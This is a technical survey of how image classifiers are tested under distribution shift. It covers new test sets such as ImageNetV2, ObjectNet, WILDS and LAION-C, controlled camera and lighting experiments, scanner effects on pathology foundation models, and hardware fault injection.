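In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested a very mild shift by making a new ImageNet test set, following the original instructions as closely as they could. They searched Flickr, a photo site, with similar queries for pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to select those that showed the right class. They chose 10,000 pictures, ten per class, and removed wrong labels by hand.

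Accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set for ImageNet, was roughly 11 to 14 points lower than on the original. The most accurate network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 pictures, sampling error is about one point either way, so it can't explain the drop. On a similar replica of CIFAR-10, the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points.

One suspicion was that years of competition had fitted the networks to the old test pictures. In that case the newest networks, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line describes the results well:

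new accuracy = 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2 points.

The better explanation is that the new pictures are harder, for reasons that are difficult to control. Recht and colleagues showed each picture to at least ten workers and recorded its selection rate, the share of workers who selected it as an example of its class. They then built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures. ImageNetV2 itself matched the selection rates of the original pictures, the second set included only pictures with a rate of at least 0.7, and the third used the pictures with the highest rates.

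| Test set | Average selection rate | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest rates | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A choice that most papers would mention only briefly, if at all, changes accuracy by 14 points. This sensitivity also casts some doubt on the headline figure. A selection rate based on about ten people is rough, so the matching must be rough too. Going by the first two rows, a mismatch of 0.05 would change accuracy by about 3.6 points, so part of the drop may come from imperfect matching rather than weakness in the networks. In either case, the rules for choosing pictures affected accuracy about ten times as much as sampling error did.

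### Other viewpoints, places and years

For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues had online workers photograph everyday objects with a phone app, deliberately varying the backgrounds and angles. The set has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. The best networks scored about 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022).

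Unusual angles explain only part of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that accuracy rises by 20 to 30 points when the network sees only the object, cut out of its scene. ObjectNet's pictures are more cluttered than ImageNet's, and an answer that correctly names the chair behind the labelled teapot counts as an error. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) therefore recommends labelling every object in each picture and scoring the answers against all of the labels. Even on the most generous assumption, a gap of at least 15 points remains. A household robot will not receive pictures with the objects already cut out, so the full drop may be more relevant for that use.

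WILDS is a collection of tasks in which the shift comes from a real application. In one of them, iWildCam, a classifier must identify the animal, if any, in a photograph from a camera trap, an automatic camera left in the wild. The test pictures come from different traps than the training pictures. A trap usually stays in one place, so its pictures share a background, an angle and similar light. A random split would put pictures from the same trap in both sets, so the test would not reveal whether the classifier relied on these shared features.

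FMoW, another WILDS task, uses satellite images from 2002 to 2013 for training and from 2016 to 2018 for testing. Both periods include all the regions, such as Africa, Europe and the Americas, and the score is the accuracy in the region where the classifier does worst. A classifier that gets 60% right in four regions and 30% in the fifth scores 30%. An average would hide that failure, especially if few of the images came from the fifth region.

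### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues' straight line turned out to be fairly general. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 classifiers and compared each one's clean accuracy with its accuracy after a shift. The points lie closest to a line if both accuracies are first stretched with the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) = u · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + v.

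The constants u and v depend on the shift. In the table, R² is the share of the variation between classifiers that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shift | Classifiers | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New pictures, same recipe (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
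| iWildCam, after pre-training on ImageNet | Unseen camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam alone | Unseen camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

In tests on CIFAR-10, older methods fell on the same line as deep networks when accuracy on the changed data was plotted against accuracy on the original test data. One such method was nearest neighbours, which gives an image the class of the most similar training images. Training a classifier for longer, with different settings, or on more images of the same kind moved it along this line but not off it.

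Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that would produce such a line, though they do not claim that it is the true explanation. Every picture has a difficulty and every classifier a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classifier with skill s has accuracy

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

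A new test set with harder pictures has a larger μ, which lowers the stretched accuracy of every classifier by the same amount. If that amount is 0.34, a classifier with 76% clean accuracy drops to about 64%, and one with 90% drops to about 83%. The better classifier loses 7 points instead of 12, although the increase in difficulty is the same for both. A shrinking drop is therefore poor evidence that newer networks have learned anything specific to handling changed conditions.

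The fitted line gives an assessor a specific prediction, unlike the loose bounds from theory. But a high R² is partly due to including classifiers that range from very weak to very strong. Two good classifiers whose accuracy on clean images differs by one percentage point may well swap ranks after the shift.

Fitting the line also requires labelled images from the new conditions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids this need by measuring how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. Where accuracy follows a line, this agreement tends to follow a similar one.

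Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 breaks the pattern, and so does a change of hospital in the Camelyon17 tissue slides. Networks with 95% clean accuracy on Camelyon17 scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Miller and colleagues also found a less regular pattern when they divided the iWildCam data differently.

The relationship can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to make the classifiers with higher clean accuracy do worse after the shift. A network has to use irrelevant details to fit wrong labels, and this may reduce its accuracy only slightly until a shift changes those details. An assessor should therefore check that the relationship holds for the shift in question before relying on it.

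### Effective robustness

If higher clean accuracy normally brings higher accuracy after a shift, a method that claims to add robustness has to beat the trend. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the difference effective robustness:

ρ = (accuracy after the shift) − β(clean accuracy),

where β is the accuracy that the trend among ordinary networks predicts. If the trend predicts 60% and a network gets 66%, its effective robustness is +6 points.

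A high value isn't enough to make a method worth using, because the method may have lowered both accuracies, with clean accuracy falling more. Taori and colleagues therefore also compare each network with the one it was made from. On a set of slightly varying video frames, adversarially trained networks were 6.7 points above the trend on average, but those with the ResNet-50 design were 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

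"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, including simulated corruptions and seven natural shifts, which use unmodified pictures. Among networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness to simulated corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average over all corruptions did, but training on those corruptions produced little effective robustness.

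This is strong evidence against using an ImageNet-C score as a general measure of robustness, but weaker evidence against simulation itself. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary, mostly clear Flickr photographs that are harder to classify for reasons nobody has fully identified, and there is no particular reason why training on simulated fog should help with them. Results on ImageNetV2 therefore can't show whether performance in simulated fog predicts performance in real fog.

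Robustness to simulated changes does sometimes carry over to real ones. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was 11.2 points above the trend. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness to simulated changes helps with real changes that look similar but probably not with others, which would reconcile the conflicting results.

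The collection method can also distort a natural test set. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that one ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while for stronger networks each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A set like this mostly reflects the weaknesses of one network, and later networks may score much higher on it.

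Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it helped unevenly. One network trained on 300 million pictures from a private Google collection lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the trend predicted a loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same collection was 0.23 points below the trend. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of ImageNet with fewer pictures or fewer classes. This changed the networks' accuracy, but they stayed on the trend line. At least at that scale, more pictures of the same kind seem not to affect effective robustness, which suggests that variety matters more than quantity.

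### Networks trained on the web

Large image-text models such as CLIP are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of varied, captioned pictures from the web. They do much better on the older shifted test sets than networks trained on ImageNet alone. This may be because they handle unfamiliar pictures better, or because their training data already included pictures like those in the test sets.

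There is good reason to suspect that models trained on large collections of web images have already seen corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a public collection of such images, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and compression. They also cite work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that test sets based on unusual styles overlap with LAION. Even a little exposure to a corruption may be enough for a model to handle it well. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on pictures with either motion blur or impulse noise, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

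Effective robustness also cannot show whether a web-trained network generalises better. Its baseline comes from networks trained on ImageNet, and ImageNet's clean test images resemble those networks' training data. ImageNet and ImageNetV2 may resemble a web-trained network's training data about equally, and the network would then lie above the baseline even if it generalised no better.

Li and colleagues therefore made LAION-C, with six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, one covers it with patches from other photographs ("stickers"), and one brightens and darkens alternate squares like a chessboard. The others use digital glitches, bent vertical lines and overlapping shapes. Each distortion has five strengths. The classifier chooses among 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing gives about 6%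 accuracy. The first column below averages all six distortions, and the other columns cover three of them.

| Classifier or observer | LAION-C | Mosaic | Chessboard | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5% | 48.8% | 97.2% | 53.4% |
| EVA02-L | 66.8% | 53.6% | 93.6% | 40.6% |
| ViT-L, trained with CLIP | 57.8% | 52.6% | 98.6% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 80.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 84.4% | 38.1% |
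| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 19.9% | 28.0% | 23.4% | 7.0% |
| Best person on each distortion | 55.2% | 58.0% | 63.4% | 35.7% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 53.1% | 29.1% |

The CLIP-trained network beats this ResNet-50 by only 7 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures, 88.3% to 81.2%, but by 38 points on LAION-C. Neither network's training data is likely to have included these distortions, so prior exposure probably does not explain the wider lead, and the large models seem to have become better at classifying unfamiliar pictures. The two networks also differ in size and design, so the comparison does not show that training on web data caused the wider lead. Of two medium-sized networks with almost the same ImageNet accuracy (85.4% and 85.5%), the web-trained one scored lower on LAION-C, at 36.4% against 47.1%. It also cuts pictures into coarser patches, which may partly explain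 its lower score.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general-purpose models that can answer questions about pictures. Both did better than the average person, but slightly worse than the best person and worse than the best specialised networks. They date from 2024 and are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

The comparison with people also needs some care. The 19 participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think the best networks then rely partly on what is left of the background, the same shortcut as recognising a dog by the grass. The networks' mistakes also overlapped only modestly with people's, which suggests the networks and the people were using different cues.

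The distortions reduce the accuracy of even large networks. A large CLIP-trained network classified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures correctly, but only 57.3% of the distorted ones in the same 16 classes. Lost information does not fully explain this drop, because further training on the distortions raised the network's accuracy on the vertical lines, for example, from 51.2% to 93.6%. The 57.3% average has little meaning outside the benchmark, because Li and colleagues set the highest distortion strength so that either people or a medium-sized network would do no better than guessing.

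LAION-C ranks networks somewhat differently from ImageNet-C. Among 40 networks that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.66, so roughly one pair of networks in six changes order. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on the new distortions, but the pictures and the code are public, and a developer who collects training data from the web may include them unknowingly. This problem doesn't arise with pictures that are taken where the classifier will be used and have never been online.

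## Laboratory tests of cameras, lighting and medical scanners

Newly collected photographs can show that a classifier performs poorly under changed conditions, but they rarely show which change caused the errors. ObjectNet's pictures, for example, differ from ImageNet's in angle, background, clutter and camera at once. In a laboratory, researchers can photograph the same object repeatedly, changing only the lamp or one camera setting. If the classifier's answer then changes, the cause is either that change or the small random differences between any two photographs.

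### From light to file

A camera produces a picture in several steps, and each affects what the classifier receives. Light first passes through the aperture, the opening in the lens. A wide aperture lets in more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus. The shutter then exposes the sensor for a set time, and a longer exposure brightens the picture but blurs anything that moves. The sensor turns the light into an electrical signal, and a higher ISO setting makes the picture brighter but usually noisier. Finally, the camera's software reduces noise, adjusts the colours and writes the file.

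Before that last step, the brightness of the picture is proportional to

E · t · S / N²,

where E is the light on the scene, t the exposure time, S the ISO setting and N the aperture number, which is larger for smaller openings. Changing N from 8 to 16 cuts the light to a quarter, and lengthening the exposure from 1/60 to 1/15 of a second makes up for it. The two photographs are equally bright, but the second has more of the scene in focus and more motion blur.

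Simulated test sets such as ImageNet-C edit finished image files. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, point out that the signal from the sensor limits what later processing can do. If each pixel can record at most 100 units of light, and the light reaching the sensor is 120 units per pixel from a white cup and 180 from the wall behind it, the sensor records 100 for both and the edge of the cup disappears. Darkening the file turns the cup and wall the same grey, whereas halving the exposure time would have recorded 60 and 90. Darkening a well-exposed photograph also does not add the noise that a sensor produces in a dark room.

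### Rephotographing ImageNet

Baek and colleagues built a test set called ImageNet-ES by showing 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a large screen in a dark room and photographing them with two ceiling lamps on or off. They photographed the half set aside for testing with 27 combinations of manual settings, and the half used for training with 64. They also took five photographs of every picture in each light with automatic exposure, bringing the total to 202,000 photographs.

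The table gives the accuracy of some of the networks they tested. The last column uses the manual setting that turned out best.

| Network | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
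| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The choice of camera setting mattered as much as the choice of network. With the best setting, EfficientNet-B0 (5 million weights) beat OpenCLIP-h (632 million weights) with automatic exposure. Some of the settings that worked best for the networks produced pictures so pale that people struggled to make out the object.

These gains are an upper limit on what a camera could achieve in practice, because Baek and colleagues picked the best setting after seeing the test results. With 1,000 pictures per setting and lamp state, luck in that choice probably inflates the gains by only a point or two. The best setting also depends on the light, which is a more serious problem. Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by up to 18.2 points at the same manual setting, so a camera would have to find a good setting for each scene without knowing the right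 answers.

One possible use of out-of-distribution detectors is to flag photographs that are too badly exposed to classify. Baek and colleagues tested whether five detectors, used with EfficientNet-B0, could accept the photographs that the network classified correctly and reject the ones it got wrong. The oldest method, which uses only the network's confidence score, did better than ViM, a newer one that also uses the network's internal values. At settings where accuracy fell almost to zero, ViM accepted many of the misclassified photographs as normal. ViM did best, however, on pictures of unfamiliar things. The first test somewhat favours the confidence score, because the task was to predict the network's errors. Even so, a detector that works well on unfamiliar things may miss badly exposed photographs of familiar ones.

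Training on edited pictures did not help with real changes in capture either. When Baek and colleagues added DeepAugment and AugMix to the basic edits used in training a ResNet-50, its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on ImageNet-ES. When no colour edits were used, replacing half of the training pictures with rephotographed ones raised accuracy from 49.6% to 55.8% on ImageNet-ES and from 51.0% to 51.8% on ImageNet-C. The training and test photographs came from the same room, screen and camera, so some of the gain on ImageNet-ES may reflect familiarity with that equipment.

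Rephotographing pictures is slow, so the simulated successor *ImageNet-sES* uses image generators instead. Each generator learns from as few as 200 real photographs to make ordinary pictures look as if they were taken in a particular light with a particular camera setting. The generators reproduce washed-out highlights at long exposures and extra noise at high ISO. Training on their pictures improved accuracy on both the real photographs of ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C. The generators are therefore a quick source of training data, but they are less suitable for testing because a generator trained on photographs from one camera in one room provides no evidence about other cameras or rooms.

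### Real objects under controlled light

A photograph of a screen cannot capture how light falls on a solid object. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) therefore photographed real objects on a table covered in grey cloth. They blacked out the room and lit the table with two lamps at 1,000 lux, about as bright as an overcast day, or 10 lux, about as bright as twilight. The objects came from ten everyday classes, such as cups, ties and laptops, and each of the 100 scenes contained two to five objects of the same class. With one camera on a tripod, they went through the combinations of shutter speed, aperture and ISO, discarded pictures that were almost entirely black or white, and kept 37,558.

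The scenes are easy, but only two of 23 classifiers did about as well on them as on ImageNet. The others lost between 10 and 50 points of accuracy. Much of this loss comes from extreme exposures. Within two stops of the camera's automatic setting (each stop doubles or halves the light), eight of the ten best classifiers matched or beat their ImageNet accuracy. All 23 did worse outside that range, especially on dark pictures.

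Some of the loss in accuracy comes from the age of the training images rather than from the camera. Most of ImageNet's photographs date from before 2009, and the networks trained or fine-tuned on it failed to recognise modern phones. Phones are one of the ten classes, so missing all of them would lower a classifier's accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

In ImageNet-ES, eight of eleven networks did worse with automatic exposure than with the average manual setting, whereas in SNAP, accuracy peaked near the automatic setting. The ImageNet-ES camera photographed a bright screen in a dark room, which is an unusual subject for a light meter, so its result is weak evidence against automatic exposure in ordinary use.

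An assessor would have to weight the SNAP results by expected use, as with ImageNet-C, because SNAP includes good and terrible exposures about equally often. By contrast, most pictures in common training collections are probably well exposed, since Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimate that 50–80% of them were taken with automatic settings.

#### Changes that people barely notice

Different combinations of camera settings can give the same exposure, so SNAP contains groups of photographs that look nearly identical. Kotseruba and Tsotsos checked whether each classifier answered consistently within these groups. They counted a classifier as unstable on a group if the standard deviation of its results was greater than their average. Even the five best classifiers were unstable on nearly 10% of the groups, and some others on more than 20%.

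These figures probably understate the problem. If a classifier gets a share p of a group right, and each answer scores 1 or 0, the ratio is

√( (1 − p) / p ),

which is above 1 only when p is below one half. A classifier that gets six of ten nearly identical photographs right has a ratio of 0.82 and passes as stable, although it is wrong on the other four.

#### The comparison with people

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also asked 43 people to name or count the objects in 8,600 of the photographs, and compared their answers with those of 13 models that answer questions about pictures. This comparison did not include the 23 classifiers. People averaged 66%, and four of the models matched or beat that, with the best at 77%. But on the best exposures, people reached 89% and the best model 80%.

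People's low average comes mainly from nearly black photographs, on which they could only guess. A file that looks black on a screen can still contain small differences between pixels, and a network receives the pixel values directly. On overexposed photographs, people did better than nearly all the models. Participants saw each photograph for only a fifth of a second, so the results are weak evidence of how well people would do with more time. The models tested were also small and date from before 2026, and much stronger ones now exist.

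The tests omit many conditions that matter in use. Kotseruba and Tsotsos used one camera model, two light levels, and motionless objects in typical poses, so SNAP cannot show how classifiers perform with a phone camera or when a long exposure blurs a moving child.

### Searching for the worst view

SNAP tries settings on a fixed grid, but an assessor can also search for the view or lighting that makes a classifier fail, as an attacker searches for the worst change to a picture's colour values. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, ran such a search in computer-generated scenes. Ten numbers described the camera's position, direction, tilt and field of view, and eleven more described each light. They trained networks on about half a million pictures of objects from 11 classes, drawing the camera and light settings evenly from fixed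 ranges. The test pictures used the same ranges, so there was no distribution shift.

The search starts from a picture that the network classifies correctly. It generates several pictures with slightly different camera settings and ranks them by the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It then draws new settings around those with the lowest probability, and continues until the network makes an error or 15 rounds have passed. For ResNet-18, it found a nearby error for 71% of the correctly classified pictures, with an average camera change of 1.83% of the full range. The first version of the paper, *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting* (2021), gives the change as less than 3.6%. When the search varied the lights instead, it succeeded for 42% of pictures, with an average change of 6.52%. Three vision transformers were more fragile, and the camera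 search found errors for 85–86% of their pictures.

A small share of the full range can still be a visible movement. In four examples for which the first version gives coordinates, the camera moved between about 1 and 12 degrees around the object. The networks were also fairly inaccurate before the search. ResNet classified about 75% of randomly chosen views of familiar objects correctly, so a search could find many errors nearby. Only about a fifth of all views were both classified correctly and able to withstand the search.

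Madan and colleagues partly addressed the objection about accuracy with a simpler experiment. They trained networks on artificial data in two well-separated classes until the networks classified more than 99% of new points correctly. The search still found an error near almost every correctly classified point unless the training set was extremely large. Adding 20,000 of these errors to 100,000 training points did not help. However, the data were lists of numbers, and nobody knows whether an accurate classifier of real photographs would do as badly. A brief error from one angle also may not matter much for a robot that can stop and look again.

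### Stains and scanners in pathology

Pathology departments routinely introduce the kinds of change that these laboratories create on purpose. A technician cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it to make the cells visible, and puts it in a scanner that photographs it at high magnification. Staining recipes vary between hospitals, and scanners also differ. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* that the optics affect sharpness, the light source affects contrast, and each manufacturer's software processes the image in its own way.

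Camelyon17, one of the WILDS tasks, tests whether a classifier can find breast cancer in lymph-node tissue from a hospital absent from its training data. Its slides come from five Dutch hospitals. Classifiers that did equally well on slides from the training hospitals differed widely at the new one. The data do not directly show why, because stain, scanner and patients all change together from one hospital to another.

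Many pathology classifiers now use a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of slides. It turns each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers called an embedding, which a simple classifier uses to predict the class. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings that one such model, Phikon-v2, produced for the Camelyon patches. Patches from the three hospitals with the same type of scanner formed a single cluster, while patches from each of the two hospitals with other scanners formed a separate cluster. Patches with and without cancer were mixed together. The scanner seems to affect this model's embeddings more than the other differences between hospitals do.

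#### The Robustness Index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured this effect with a Robustness Index. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings. The index is the total number of these neighbours, across all patches, with the same cancer type as the original patch, divided by the total number from the same hospital. An index above 1 means that cancer type has more influence than hospital on which patches the model treats as similar.

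Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only one of ten models to score above 1. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier using its embeddings identified which of five hospitals a patch came from with 99.3% accuracy. When a classifier based on Phikon-v2 got a patch's cancer type wrong, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same hospital as the patch, compared with about 20% expected if hospitals had no influence.

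Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the work to 20 models and 34 medical centres in a benchmark called PathoROB. It uses a different formula with the same name:

A / (A + B),

where A counts neighbours with the same class from another hospital, and B counts neighbours with another class from the same hospital. Suppose that of 50 neighbours, 25 share both class and hospital, 5 share only the class, 15 share only the hospital, and 5 share neither. The original index is 30/40, or 0.75, and the new one is 5/20, or 0.25. A score of 1 on the old scale corresponds to 0.5 on the new one.

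*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB, and that models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). These scores are averages, and a model's scores can differ widely between datasets. Filiot and colleagues report that Phikon-v2 averages 0.47 but scores 0.77 on one dataset and 0.02 on Camelyon.

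A model with a high index can still be inaccurate on new slides. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on prostate cancer grading, using nine slides from one hospital. Accuracy was 72–80% when the training and test patches came from the same slide, but 47–60% on a new slide. Virchow2, the best model on the original index, tied for the lowest accuracy on new slides. Nine slides are too few to rank the models reliably, but accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points for every model, which shows that a change of hospital is not the only cause of lower accuracy.

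#### Scanning the same slide again

Scanning the same slide on several scanners isolates the scanner's effect, because the tissue and stain stay the same. Carloni and colleagues scanned 323 lung-cancer specimens on six scanners and used five foundation models to predict a mutation in the EGFR gene, which helps doctors choose a treatment. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of the prediction scores across scanners by the absolute value of the average score. The mean ratio was between 0.32 and 0.45, depending on the model. The scanner therefore affects the predictions, but the ratio is hard to interpret clinically. Raw scores can be positive or negative, so an average near zero inflates the ratio, and the ratio doesn't measure how many patients would get a different result.

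In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 384 breast-cancer slides scanned on five devices. The models' ranking of patients by risk stayed largely stable, but their calibration changed with the scanner. A standard measure of ranking can therefore miss a harmful error. For example, if one scanner lowers every patient's predicted risk by 0.1, the ranking is unchanged, but a patient at 0.55 falls below a treatment threshold of 0.5.

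#### Remedies

Rescanned slides can also serve as training data. Carloni and colleagues added a small network that learns to move embeddings of the same specimen from different scanners closer together, and embeddings of different specimens from the same scanner further apart. This reduced the variation between scanners by 69% for the model Phikon but by only 8% for Gigapath. Mutation predictions improved slightly for all five models. All six test scanners could also appear in training, so the main results do not show how well the method works on a scanner it was not trained on.

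Two studies from 2026 change the foundation model itself, so every classifier built on it can benefit. In July, Filiot and colleagues raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) notes that they did not publish their training method, and describes an open alternative called SPECTRA.

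SPECTRA uses tissue samples with 13 stains and seven scanners. Software has matched the same locations across all 91 versions. The model receives a patch from one version and must find its counterpart among 900 patches from another. All 900 share the same stain and scanner, so the model can identify the right one only from the tissue. The method trains added weights that total less than 5% of the original model's size. It raised the index of all seven models tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. The table shows the five models that both studies used.

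| Model | Index before | After July method | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The SPECTRA gains are slightly overstated because its developers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. Stronger evidence is that the models also improved at matching tissue across stains and scanners they had not trained on, and at most other pathology tasks. But calibration got worse for four of the seven models, which matters because Thiringer and colleagues found that scanner differences disturb calibration.

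A hospital that cannot retrain its model could correct the model's embeddings instead. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, estimate a scanner's effect on the embedding of one region from other regions of the same slide. Correcting for this effect reduced the average distance between embeddings of the same tissue from different scanners by 16.3–38.5%, but a smaller distance does not necessarily improve diagnosis.

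Removing differences between scanners could also remove useful information about the disease. After SPECTRA training, accuracy on one set of patches from TCGA, a large public cancer archive, fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The hospital can indicate the type of cancer in TCGA, so the models may have stopped using that shortcut, real signs of disease, or both. A test set in which every hospital supplies the same mix of cancers could help show which, because the hospital would no longer help predict the cancer.

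## Fault injection: errors in the hardware that runs the classifier

A fault in the processor or memory can change a classifier's answer even when the picture is normal and the developers' weights are correct. Computers store each weight, and each intermediate value that one layer passes to the next (an activation), as a row of bits. A neutron from cosmic radiation, heat, ageing or a dip in voltage can flip one of these bits. Small devices are particularly vulnerable because their designers lower the voltage to save power and have little room for protective circuits, according to *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026).

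Many faults have no effect, because the program never uses the affected value or the change is too small to matter. Others crash the program, which someone can notice. The most dangerous outcome is silent data corruption, which *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a wrong result without any warning from the hardware. Researchers cause faults on purpose, a method called fault injection, to learn how often this corruption changes a classifier's decision.

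### Which bits matter

An ordinary 32-bit number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number e, and 23 bits for a fraction m. Its value is normally

(−1)ˢ · 2^(e − 127) · (1 + m).

For 0.5, e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, which is 254, and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes 0.5 by only 0.00000006. The effect also depends on the original value. For the number 3, e is 128, or 10000000, so flipping the same top bit produces a number very close to zero.

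In a 16-bit format with five exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. A flip in an 8-bit integer changes it by at most 128 steps, so if each step represents 0.01, the weight changes by at most 1.28. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) uses tests of individual bit positions to determine which upper bits of each floating-point format a memory should protect.

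Chips that use 8-bit weights still add up the products in 32-bit registers, called accumulators. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues simulated such a chip register by register in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (2025). For each picture, they ran the network once without a fault and then repeatedly with one flipped bit in a random register at a random moment. In a simple network for handwritten digits, up to about 25% of flips in the accumulator changed the class, while flips in the 8-bit registers rarely did. A sum of 100 products of 8-bit numbers cannot exceed about 1.6 million, but one flip can change a 32-bit register by more than a billion. An accumulator also holds its sum for a long time, so a fault has more opportunity to do damage.

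The worst figure was about 2.5% for a small convolutional network on the same digits, and about 30% for nearly the same network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy without faults was 98.6% on the digits and 70.8% on CIFAR-10. Jonckers and colleagues think a less certain network leaves less margin for numerical errors.

The effect of an error also depends on the layer where it occurs, because an early error spreads through everything that follows. *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) found that about 15–20% of errors in a transformer's first stage, which turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers, changed the predicted class. Errors in later layers were more common but rarely changed it. Running the first stage twice would protect against errors there with little extra computation.

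Debnath and colleagues use each layer's sensitivity to faults to decide which chip in a device should run it. Under simulated faults, accuracy was on average 9.81 percentage points higher than with a plan that considered only speed and energy, but the networks ran 2.38% slower.

### Sampling faults in software

The cheapest method is to flip a bit while a network runs in ordinary software and check whether its answer changes. It requires no access to the chip, but even a tiny network has too many possible faults for routine testing. Assessors therefore sample, and a standard formula gives the number of injections:

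n = Z² · p · (1 − p) / E².

Here p is the expected share of faults that change the answer, E is the margin of error, and Z is 2.576 for 99% confidence. With the cautious choice of p = 0.5, a margin of one percentage point requires about 16,600 injections. *ESupNNet* (2026) instead solves the formula for E to find the margin its injections achieved, which was below 2% in the worst case.

Rare failures take many more samples to measure, as with random alterations to a picture. If only 0.01% of faults change the answer, estimating that share to within 0.005 percentage points would take about 265,000 injections. The total also grows quickly when an assessor wants a separate estimate for every layer and bit position.

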